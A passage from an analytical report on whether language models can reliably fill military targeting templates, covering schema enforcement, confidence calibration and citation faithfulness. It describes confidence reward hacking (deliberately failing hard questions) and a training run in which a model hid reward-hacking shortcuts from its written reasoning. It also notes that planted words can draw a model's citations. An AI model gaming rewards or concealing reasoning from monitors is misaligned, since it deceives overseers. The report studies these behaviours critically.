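because none of the Z values, one for each of the answer's T tokens, can exceed 1. In the worked example, if "low" is correct, its probability rises from 5% to 25%. If "unknown" is correct, it falls from 80% to zero, because the schema breaks the proof's first condition. The proof also says nothing about reasoning that the model writes inside the template.

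In tests on eleven open-weight models, constrained decoding mostly matched or beat unconstrained output when the prompt and format were the same, which is consistent with the proof. There are exceptions elsewhere. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, for example, constraints cut the first-attempt accuracy of a very large model, Hermes 4 405B, from 92.5% to 35%, although accuracy reached 100% after repairs.

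Asking for a format may reduce accuracy even if masking does little harm. To separate the two effects, Lee and colleagues tested ten models using the same prompt with and without masking. For the six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it without masking. Three of the four commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format.

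The gap between open and commercial models matters for Maven because its options include Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron. When a small Nemotron model, not necessarily the one in Maven, had to answer in JSON, it scored 14 points lower on graduate-level science questions but 8 points higher on logic puzzles.

Fan's results look at first as if they contradict Lee's, because Haiku 4.5 did terribly:

| Model and test | Free reasoning | Inside a long JSON template |
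|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, hard mathematics | 89% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, same test | 89% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, four times the token limit | 89% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini, same test | 62% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, competition mathematics | 96% | 91% |

Haiku's score fell mostly because half of its answers hit the token limit. Fan's template was also long and repetitive. With a template that had just one field for reasoning, Haiku scored 90%, which fits what Lee and colleagues found with simple formats. The drop for Opus was measured on 133 problems and could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

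When Fan repeated the test of Sonnet with the long template, accuracy fell from 93% to 60–63%. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the company's service, not to the format. But Sonnet's scores with free reasoning and with shorter templates stayed the same, so whatever changed seems to have affected long templates in particular. After a staff tests a template, the model's accuracy with it could fall sharply within months, even if the staff changes nothing.

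A short template with a field for reasoning probably reduces a strong current model's performance little or not at all. This is less certain for a template as long as the one for Building 12, which has about 14 fields and several rows of evidence. The studies by Nguyen and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues used simple formats, and nearly all the tests had a single correct answer, which intelligence questions often lack at the time they are asked.

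### Reasoning first and transcribing afterwards

Tam and colleagues also tested a remedy that most later studies support. The model first answers in ordinary prose, and a second request converts that prose into the template. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy over a single pass in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Having the model write out its reasoning in a scratchpad first helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11. In Fan's tests, the two steps recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's.

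Using two requests doesn't always work best. On the word puzzle, one of the six models that Nguyen and colleagues tested did best when it reasoned inside the JSON. The second request also roughly doubles the number of tokens. The same group's earlier paper, *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), avoids most of this increase by letting the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, which starts the masking. In the group's later tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens.

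Transcription can introduce errors, because the second step can drop a qualification that the first included. It also can't fix a badly designed field. The model's prose may correctly conclude that the sources don't establish who uses Building 12, but if the template offers only "low", "moderate" and "high", the second step must still enter one of them.

### What a schema can guarantee

At best, a schema guarantees that the required fields are present, that each has the right type, and that every value is one the designer permitted. Even this depends on the software. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas and counted how often several tools produced output that complied. They used a very small model, except for the commercial services:

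| Tool | Easy schemas (10–30 fields) | Hard schemas (100–500 fields) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 65% | 13% |
| Outlines | 59% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 79% | 28% |
| Guidance | 86% | 41% |
| OpenAI's service | 29% | 9% |

OpenAI's figures are low mainly because the service rejected most schemas up front for using features it didn't support. When it accepted a schema, its output complied 97–100% of the time. XGrammar tended to fail more dangerously, by letting through output that the schema forbade. In an official test suite with 45 categories of schema features, it did this in 38 categories, while Guidance did so in one. The tools may well have improved since January 2025, but checking the finished record with a separate program takes little effort.

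The guarantee also covers only the form of the output, not whether its values are correct. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that take customers' orders. Enforcing a schema barely changed how often the strongest model got the order right, which was 81.3% of the time with the schema and 83.0% with a prompt alone. The paper recommends never letting such output trigger a transaction until a program has checked it against the rules of the business. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes the worrying case as "wrong answer, valid schema", and *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores the accuracy of the values separately from compliance with the schema for the same reason.

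Some of what a schema can't check is still easy for other software. *Prove What You Can* used a program to confirm that each step of an argument cited an earlier step that really existed, and a targeting template could treat its row numbers the same way:

| Requirement for Building 12 | Can the schema enforce it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The likelihood is a number from 0 to 1 | Yes | Known outcomes, to test whether such numbers are accurate |
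| Every row has a date | Yes | The source, to confirm that somebody observed the building on that date |
| The rationale cites only rows that exist | No | A program that compares the row numbers |
| An old decisive source leads to "hold and verify" | No | A program that calculates the source's age |
| The table includes every document the search found | No | A program that compares the table with the search log |
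| The new fence counts against military use | No | A person who looks at the image |

The search log covers only what the software could reach, so a record on the Minab school could have passed every automatic check in this table even if it left out the analyst's 2019 note.

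## Can the scores be calibrated?

A schema can require a likelihood between 0 and 1, but only a record of outcomes can show whether such numbers are accurate. To get a Brier score for N cases, a staff averages the squared differences between each stated probability p and its outcome y (1 for true, 0 for false):

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Expected calibration error (ECE) works on groups of cases. Software sorts the N forecasts into bands, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and finds the gap in each band between the average probability and the share of claims that proved true. It then averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of cases, n_b:

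ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average probability in band b − share true in band b|

Lower is better on both. Suppose three systems estimate the likelihood of military use for the same ten buildings, five of which turn out to be military:

| System | Likelihoods | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.8 for five buildings, four of them military; 0.2 for the other five, one of them military | 0.16 | 0 | 0.80 |
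| Flat | 0.5 for all ten | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Inflated | 0.9 for the five military buildings; 0.7 for the five civilian ones | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The graded system's scores are off by 0.2 on eight buildings and by 0.8 on two, so its Brier score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. The inflated system's ECE is 0.5 × |0.9 − 1| + 0.5 × |0.7 − 0| = 0.40. The last column, AUROC, measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen military building has a higher score than a randomly chosen civilian one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

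The flat system is perfectly calibrated, but it gives all ten buildings the same score, so it can't help anyone choose between them, and no relabelling could fix that. Staff with records of past outcomes could correct the inflated system by reading 0.9 as "military" and 0.7 as "civilian". Without those records, the inflated system is more dangerous than the flat one, because a reader would take 0.7 to mean "likely military" and might list five civilian buildings as targets.

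The flat and inflated systems have the same Brier score for different reasons. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compares models using the Murphy decomposition, which expresses the Brier score as miscalibration, minus the ability to separate cases, plus the uncertainty in the outcomes. The decomposition gives 0 − 0 + 0.25 for the flat system and 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 for the inflated one.

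A useless system looks even better when most entries in the database are right. If 950 of 1,000 entries are right, a system that scores every entry 0.95 has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.0475. It also gives the 50 wrong entries, all civilian buildings, a 95% likelihood of military use. A low Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a constant forecast.

### Four ways to get a score

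| Method | What it measures | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to state a number | What the model writes when asked how sure it is | The number changes with the wording of the request, or is high for nearly everything |
| Read the token probabilities | How likely the model was to write that answer | The model had already settled on the answer, or could phrase it in several ways |
| Repeat the question and count agreement | How consistently the model gives the answer | Every run repeats the same mistake |
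| Train a separate predictor | How often similar answers were right in the past | The new cases differ from the old ones |

The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is, which works with any model. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 with 99 trivia questions. The stated scores separated right from wrong answers very well, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. But when the researchers kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for a score, 4% to 9% of the scores crossed a threshold of 0.8. At that rate, rewording the request would move 40 to 90 entries on a list of 1,000 targets across the threshold.

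Token probabilities can rank answers well and still be far too high. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested them on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, where they had the best AUROC of any method (0.72) but an ECE of 0.36. The model usually commits to an answer while reasoning, so the answer's tokens are nearly certain by the time it writes them. A template that puts the reasoning first would have the same problem. Constrained decoding also inflates the probabilities of the permitted values, because it masks all the others. In the earlier example, masking raised "moderate" from 10% to 50%, so software should read the probabilities before applying the mask.

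Agreement among a model's repeated answers is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. Meyer and colleagues drew three more answers to each question, and in six of the 17 cases where a model's original answer was wrong, all three repeated the error.

Agreement between answers can still add information to a model's stated confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 17 tasks. Compared with a single stated number, averaging agreement and stated confidence over two answers raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.84 in mathematics, but only from 0.69 to 0.75 in the humanities. On law questions, a single stated number had an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than chance. Meyer and colleagues found no reliable gain from combining the two signals, but their data included only 17 errors, so they could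 easily have missed a gain.

A separate predictor learns from answers that people have marked right or wrong. One kind, a probe, is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Signals to Transfer* that 128 to 256 marked answers were enough to train a useful probe, but it performed clearly worse on other datasets and worse still on other kinds of task. Hosted models don't usually expose their activations, so a staff using one would need a predictor that reads the finished text. Damani and colleagues trained a second language model to do that. Its ECE was 0.07 on the kind of question it was trained on and 0.24 on others.

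### How accurate are the numbers that recent models state?

In most of these studies, "confidence" means a model's probability that its own answer is right, not how well founded that probability is.

Models are overconfident on average, but the error varies with the difficulty of the task. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34% confidence, but the true probability was about 10%. On easy tests, most were underconfident. A staff therefore can't fix the scores by subtracting the average gap of nine points from each, because that would make the scores on easy cases worse and leave most of the error in the hard ones.

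Models also differ widely. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would give a Brier score of about 0.19 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.37.

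A quarter of those questions, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, could be answered only by someone who had been there. The better models mostly stated about 25% confidence on these, which is encouraging. But they had no document that seemed to answer these questions, whereas a model asked about Building 12 has a database entry that seems to answer the question but is 12 years out of date.

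Conflicting documents are known to worsen calibration, at least in small models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters a correct passage, with or without two passages that contradicted it. In the two models they examined closely, the contradictions raised ECE by about a third but hardly changed average confidence. Adding irrelevant passages even raised average confidence. They propose training models to rely on what they learned in training when sources conflict. That may work for trivia, but a model has learned nothing about Building 12 in training, so a conflict there should widen the range instead.

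Small models' stated confidence can also be uninformative even when there is no conflict. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong. Their token probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 of the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, but it settled nine. Its Brier score was 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every conjecture a 50% chance, or the 0.09 it would have scored by giving each one the true rate of 10%.

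The ranking was still somewhat informative (AUROC 0.71). The model settled four of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher and five of the other 70, although with only nine successes, some of that difference could be due to chance.

Part of the overconfidence probably comes from selection. A model that keeps only the problems it rates above 50% will disproportionately keep the ones it has overrated, even if its errors cancel out over all problems. A targeting system that nominates its most confident cases selects in the same way, so its scores could be well calibrated across all the buildings in a city but too high for the thousand highest-scoring ones.

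Newer models don't necessarily give better probabilities. Li and colleagues asked six models about 3,000 resolved prediction-market questions, with no search or background material. On events after the models' training data ended, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.18 to 0.19, against 0.22 for a constant forecast at the base rate. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse overall than the older Opus 4.1, and on 34 geopolitical questions it scored 0.23 against Opus 4.1's 0.10. Thirty-four questions is a small sample, and a system with access to search might do much better. Still, upgrading the model could make the likelihood field less accurate without anyone noticing.

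### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can train models to state better probabilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs nothing. Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty for the stated confidence q:

Reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong one at 90% costs 0.81. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals

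p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating that probability honestly.

The first term is needed because, under the Brier penalty alone, an honest model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.24 on average, but would lose nothing by giving an absurd answer and stating 0%. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can happen selectively on real datasets. Even with the first term, doubling the weight of the penalty creates the same incentive. The expected reward for an honest model becomes p(2p − 1), where p is its chance of being right. This is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so the model gains by deliberately failing the hard questions, and its calibration would still look excellent.

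Damani and colleagues tested their reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 questions, from some of which they had removed one or both of the paragraphs that held the answer:

| | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, six other tasks | ECE, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
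| Reward with Brier penalty | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 on the trained task is very good, and the task's missing paragraphs make it a reasonable stand-in for work with incomplete evidence. On other tasks, the method halved the error but left an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. A targeting staff should expect a gap closer to 21 points unless it can train on its own resolved cases.

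Training of this kind can also lower ECE without teaching a model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found this when they applied Damani's reward to an 8-billion-parameter model. Before training, the models they examined stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts a value in proportion to how often the model produces it, so a model that rarely writes 0.3 gets little training on when 0.3 is right.

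They therefore add a step beforehand. The untrained model produces 50 answers to each question, and each answer's target confidence is the average of the share that were right and its own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. They then train the model on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. With this step, ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general questions. The calibration error on general questions is still large, and AUROC on them barely improved, from 0.69 to 0.71.

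### A test on real threat reports

The nearest public test to intelligence work comes from computer security. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, used 350 real reports on hacking campaigns, with an average length of about 3,000 words. Three models had to extract the campaign, the group behind it, the software vulnerabilities it exploited and its method of attack. The researchers tested calibration only on GPT-4o, because the other commercial models didn't provide token probabilities. The ECE was:

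| Item | No examples in the prompt | Examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Group | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Vulnerability | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Attack method | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Examples made calibration slightly worse throughout, and fine-tuning (further training on sample reports) made it much worse for three of the four items. The fine-tuning rewarded correct extraction, not accurate confidence, so the result doesn't contradict Damani's. But a staff that adapts a model to its own reports has to test the scores again.

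To measure consistency, Mezzi and colleagues ran each model ten times on identical input with randomness turned down as far as possible. For extraction, the 90% intervals for average performance were at most three points wide. Fine-tuned GPT-4o consistently scored 0.55 to 0.56 on campaigns, but it was badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.48. A steady average can also hide changes in individual answers, since a new error on one report may offset a correction on another.

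The exact calibration figures deserve some caution. For attack methods, the paper reports a Brier score of 0.46 and an ECE of 0.13. With the usual definitions and ten bands, that ECE implies a Brier score below about 0.40, so the paper may have calculated one of them differently. Mezzi and colleagues call the models overconfident, but neither measure shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Multiplying token probabilities can even make a model seem underconfident, because hacking groups often have several names and the model may split its probability among them. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the study is better evidence that scores need testing on real reports than of how badly a current model would do.

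### Why a good test score may not carry over to targets

All of these tests score predictions against known answers. Prediction markets exclude questions that nobody can settle, because traders need to be paid. In targeting, the right answer may never be known, because a strike may destroy the evidence and nobody may go back to check a target that the staff decided not to strike.

Recorded outcomes can be misleading. Suppose a system gives 100 buildings a 90% likelihood of military use, and 80 of them are military. Analysts confirm 60 of those 80 from secondary explosions or intercepted messages, but they establish civilian use for only five of the other 20. In the record, the system is correct for 60 of 65 buildings, or 92%. It looks well calibrated, although its actual error rate is 20%, twice what its scores imply.

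Targeting decisions also change what can be observed later. An enemy who learns that a building is off the target list may move into it, and a warning before a strike may empty a building that was in use. If the person who assesses the strike consults the same database as the model, an outdated entry can mislead them both, and the assessment will then seem to confirm the entry.

Calibration also depends on how common real targets are among the cases a system sees. Suppose that half of the buildings it examined in one theatre were military, and that its 0.8 was correct there. The odds were 4 to 1, and they came entirely from the evidence, because the starting odds were even. In another theatre, only a fifth of the buildings are military, so the starting odds are 1 to 4. The same evidence now gives odds of

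4 × 1/4 = 1

which is a probability of 50%. The model will still write 0.8 unless somebody tells it about the change. Here the evidence was equally strong in both places, and differences in construction, camouflage or record-keeping could make the error larger.

### How many resolved cases are enough?

Suppose a staff finds that 90% of a system's judgements were right. The Wilson formula, used earlier for ten and a hundred buildings, gives these ranges for the true accuracy:

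| Resolved cases | Correct | 95% interval | Errors per 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% | 28 to 301 |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% | 55 to 174 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% | 83 to 120 |

Twenty cases are too few to distinguish an excellent system from one that is wrong almost a third of the time. A thousand cases are enough to estimate overall accuracy, but spreading them evenly over ten probability bands leaves only 100 in each, so the estimate for each band has a wider confidence interval. A staff would need about 300 cases with no errors to show with 95% confidence that a system errs less than 1% of the time.

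These figures assume that the cases are independent, and targets often aren't. If 100 buildings lie in ten compounds, ten in each, and errors within a compound have a correlation of 0.5, the buildings carry as much information as 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 18, independent cases. One old survey of a base could easily produce errors that are correlated in this way.

ECE is unreliable in small samples for another reason. With 100 cases spread evenly over ten bands, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated system an ECE of about 0.10. A value of 0.12 would therefore be almost no evidence of a problem, and 0.08 would not be a notably good result.

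A staff could fix some of this by picking buildings at random, regardless of what the system recommended, and having analysts establish their use from new imagery without seeing the scores. That would avoid the selective record, but it would take the analysts' time, and the results would apply only to that model, that kind of question and that theatre.

### What to show without a record

The evidence is mixed on whether a broad band is safer than a number. Wang and colleagues trained the same model to state its confidence either as low, medium or high, or as a number from 0.00 to 1.00. With Damani's reward alone, the three labels had a lower ECE on general questions (0.24 against 0.33) but separated right from wrong answers less well (AUROC 0.64 against 0.69). After the extra training step, the numerical scale was better on both measures. A band can also be miscalibrated just as a number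 can, for example if "likely" means 55–80% but only 40% of the judgements given that label prove true. The main advantage of bands is that testing three of them takes fewer resolved cases than testing ten.

A track record beside the score gives the reader more evidence for judging it. For example, the field might read "0.85; 18 of 20 checked cases in this band were correct, same model and theatre". The small number of cases is itself a useful warning, provided the record also states who checked them and how they chose them. For Building 12, the accurate entry would probably be "no comparable cases".

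In that situation, the template should leave out a number that the model has merely stated. The 0.15 worked out earlier for Building 12 is different, because a reader can see the assumed rates and change them. Without a number, though, a commander still has to form some estimate and may take it from the tone of the rationale. An analyst's range with its assumptions, or "not established", is therefore better than an empty field.

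The model's own score can still help staff choose which targets to check, because the recent studies mostly find it better at ranking cases than at giving their probabilities. A staff with time to check 100 of 1,000 targets a day could start with the lowest scores. It shouldn't use all 100 checks there, because it would then miss the mistakes among high-scoring targets. If it drew 20 of each day's checks at random from the remaining targets, after five days it would have 100 resolved cases and a first usable estimate of how often the high scores are wrong.

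## Do the rationale, evidence rows and gaps reflect the sources?

A staff needs hundreds of resolved cases to check a likelihood score, but it can check the evidence behind a single recommendation on the day it arrives. Attribution means linking a generated statement to the source that is supposed to support it, and it can fail in four ways. For the school directory in the Building 12 case, the tests are:

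| Test | Question about the school directory | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there such a directory, with such an entry? | Software looks up the identifier |
| Accuracy | Does the entry give a primary school on this street? | Software matches the quotation, and a person reads the text around it |
| Support | Does a school on the street make military use of Building 12 less likely? | A person or a second model judges |
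| Influence | Would the likelihood have been different without the directory? | Software removes the directory and runs the model again |

A model could quote the directory exactly and still conclude that the school is in Building 12, even though the entry gives no building number. Published "citation accuracy" figures often cover only one or two of these tests.

When recent models cite from a fixed list, the sources they cite usually exist, but reporting those sources accurately is harder. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), at most 1.2% of any model's citations matched no record on the list, and several models had no such citations. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) found no invented references in the searches it scored, but Google's NotebookLM altered seven quotations. Another quotation, attributed to an article, came from a referee's comment.

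### Citation recall and precision

Two measures of support are standard. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) credits them to ALCE, a 2023 benchmark by Gao and colleagues. In simplified form:

Citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements

Citation precision = citations that help to support their statement / all citations

Suppose a model writes this rationale for Building 12:

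| Statement | Row cited | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The database listed the building as storage in 2014 | 1 | Yes |
| A fence now separates it from the base | 2 | Yes |
| It has its own street entrance | 2 | Yes |
| A primary school occupies it | 4 | No, the directory gives only the street |
| Nobody has seen soldiers there this year | None | No |

Recall is 3/5 (60%) and precision is 3/4 (75%). If the model attached all four rows to every statement, recall would stay at 60% but precision would fall to 3/20 (15%).

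Both measures would rise to 100% if the model wrote only the first statement and left out the fence and the school. "Recall" here covers the statements that the model wrote, not the sources that it should have used, so a badly one-sided rationale can get a perfect score.

The result also depends on whether partial support counts. *InsightRAG* (2026), for example, combines full and partial support into one "supported" rate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, reported the two separately. They gave 14 models sections of clinical guidelines and 222 synthetic questions, and told them to attach an exact quotation to every claim. The figures are shares of each model's claims:

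| Model | Has an exact quotation | Quotation supports at least part | Quotation supports all of it | Supports all, after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Opus 5's results are nearly perfect when partial support counts, but poor when full support is required. In most cases the missing support was in the guideline, but the model had quoted too little of it. This is fairly easy to improve in an evidence table by requiring a quotation that covers every part of the observation, including the place and date. About 15% of Opus 5's claims still lacked full support after a search for better quotations.

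### Results outside a fixed set of documents

Models do worse when they have to find the sources themselves. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports citing web pages. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of the statements matched the page they cited. A reader who clicks a link and sees a relevant page could easily assume it supports the statement when it doesn't.

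When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, so that the models could search more, accuracy fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the fall to information overload, but I am not sure about the cause, because longer searches may also lead to more specific claims, which are harder to support. Either way, a staff shouldn't assume that a table with more sources has more accurate rows.

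These percentages depend on automated checkers, which make mistakes. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 of Google's AI-written summaries on medical questions. Its checker found support for 47.1% of the statements with citations that it could assess. The checker was stricter than human coders, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%.

The newest evidence comes from a task close to gap detection. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six frontier systems, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anybody had already studied each of 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers. The systems could search only earlier papers, so the correct answer was no. In 43 cases a system said that a cited paper answered or nearly answered the question, and in 34 of them it was wrong.

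The models caught most of these errors when Zyskind asked them to check each cited paper separately, rejecting 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions. On a larger set of constructed questions, the separate check rejected 120 of 138 wrong descriptions (87%) and 15 of 245 correct ones (6%). It seems well worth adding a second pass that checks one evidence row at a time, without the rationale.

### A pipeline that acts on its evidence

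*From Sandbox to Enforcement* (Kekatos, Curcă and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat-intelligence pipeline in which the evidence determines what software may do automatically. The pipeline runs malware on an isolated machine, called a sandbox, and turns the record of the run into objects such as a file's fingerprint or an internet address that the malware contacted. An object is eligible for automatic blocking if at least one source besides the sandbox confirms it. Behaviour seen only in the sandbox goes to an analyst, and a lone address is used only as context.

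Kekatos and colleagues ran 35 malware samples, which produced 489 objects, and 48 of these (9.8%) passed the gate. But 34 of the 48 were fingerprints that matched MalwareBazaar, the public database from which the researchers had downloaded the samples, so a match was almost guaranteed. As they point out, only the other 14 objects (2.9% of the total) had independent confirmation.

A language model then writes a summary of each sample and must cite an object for every statement. In the paper's worked example, 15 of 16 statements did so. The full set of 437 statements looks much worse:

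| Statement | Number | Share | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites an object that exists | 121 | 27.7% | Shows it with the citation |
| Cites nothing | 263 | 60.2% | Shows it as "unsupported" |
| Cites an object that does not exist | 53 | 12.1% | Deletes it |

The template probably caused part of this. It calls for likely impact and recommended mitigations even when a sample has produced only one or two objects, and a sandbox record can't contain a recommendation. For the 11 samples with the most evidence, 79% of statements cited a real object. The model was also fairly small, with 14 billion parameters.

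The deletions are useful because no invented reference reached an analyst. But the software checks only whether a cited object exists, so a statement that cites a real but irrelevant object would count among the 27.7%. An analyst's brief check found no such cases, but Kekatos and colleagues don't present it as a full study.

Research on open-source intelligence has the same weakness. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies and distinguishes drafting a report from producing verified intelligence. In verified intelligence, a reader can trace every claim to a source, confidence levels are calibrated, disagreements between sources are visible, and an analyst has looked for errors and planted content. None of the studies showed a system that fully met this standard.

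Only one of the 74 studies surveyed by Palmieri and colleagues measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system made things up. On a private dataset and under favourable conditions, the system's fabrication rate was 4%, and 96% of its citations were accurate. If citation errors are independent and each row has one citation, about 15% of four-row evidence tables would contain at least one error (1 − 0.96⁴). Palmieri and colleagues selected the studies by hand, and classified systems would not appear in them, so the survey shows a lack of public evidence but doesn't rule out such a system.

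### Citations that come after the answer

A citation can be correct even if the model never used the source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls such a citation correct but unfaithful. A model might recall an answer from its training and then attach a document that happens to support it.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a citation moves:

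1. A model answers a question from five passages and cites one passage for each sentence.
2. The researchers copy four words of a sentence into a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers again, and they check whether it now cites the altered passage.

In one case, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article about Ledger was still among the five passages.

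The citation moved for 9% to 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on one based on web pages. Three agents that other groups had trained to find correct answers did no better than the model they started from. All four models have 7 billion parameters, so rates for current frontier models could be quite different.

I think the experiment proves slightly less than Khan and Bhuyan conclude. The four added words give the altered passage a real but weak connection to the claim. When the citation moves to that passage, we learn that matching words can attract citations, but the original citation may still have been faithful. This is still worrying for targeting, because anyone who can add a sentence to a document might draw citations toward it.

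Removing documents tests their influence more directly. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that correctly answered whether two film directors had the same nationality and cited exactly the right two documents. ProvenAI's software then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the citations. This is a single case, and a changed citation matters less than a changed answer.

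For Building 12, a staff can work out roughly what should happen, using the invented rates from the earlier calculation:

| Document removed | Likelihood of military use |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Informant report | 14% |
| School directory | 33% |
| Satellite imagery | 39% |

A model doesn't need to match these figures, but the likelihood it gives should rise when the staff remove the imagery. If it writes 0.15 every time, the evidence table probably had little effect on the number. The staff would need several runs per document, because a model's answers vary from run to run. They should also remove all copies of a document together, since removing one of three may change nothing.

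### Why the rationale may not explain the recommendation

The rationale is generated text, not a log of the computation behind the recommendation. Training can make the rationale differ more from that computation, as an accident at Google showed.

During a small training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or "reward hack", is a way to score well in training without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, and Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

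If the signs track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run that produced these figures was not part of any production model, so they don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

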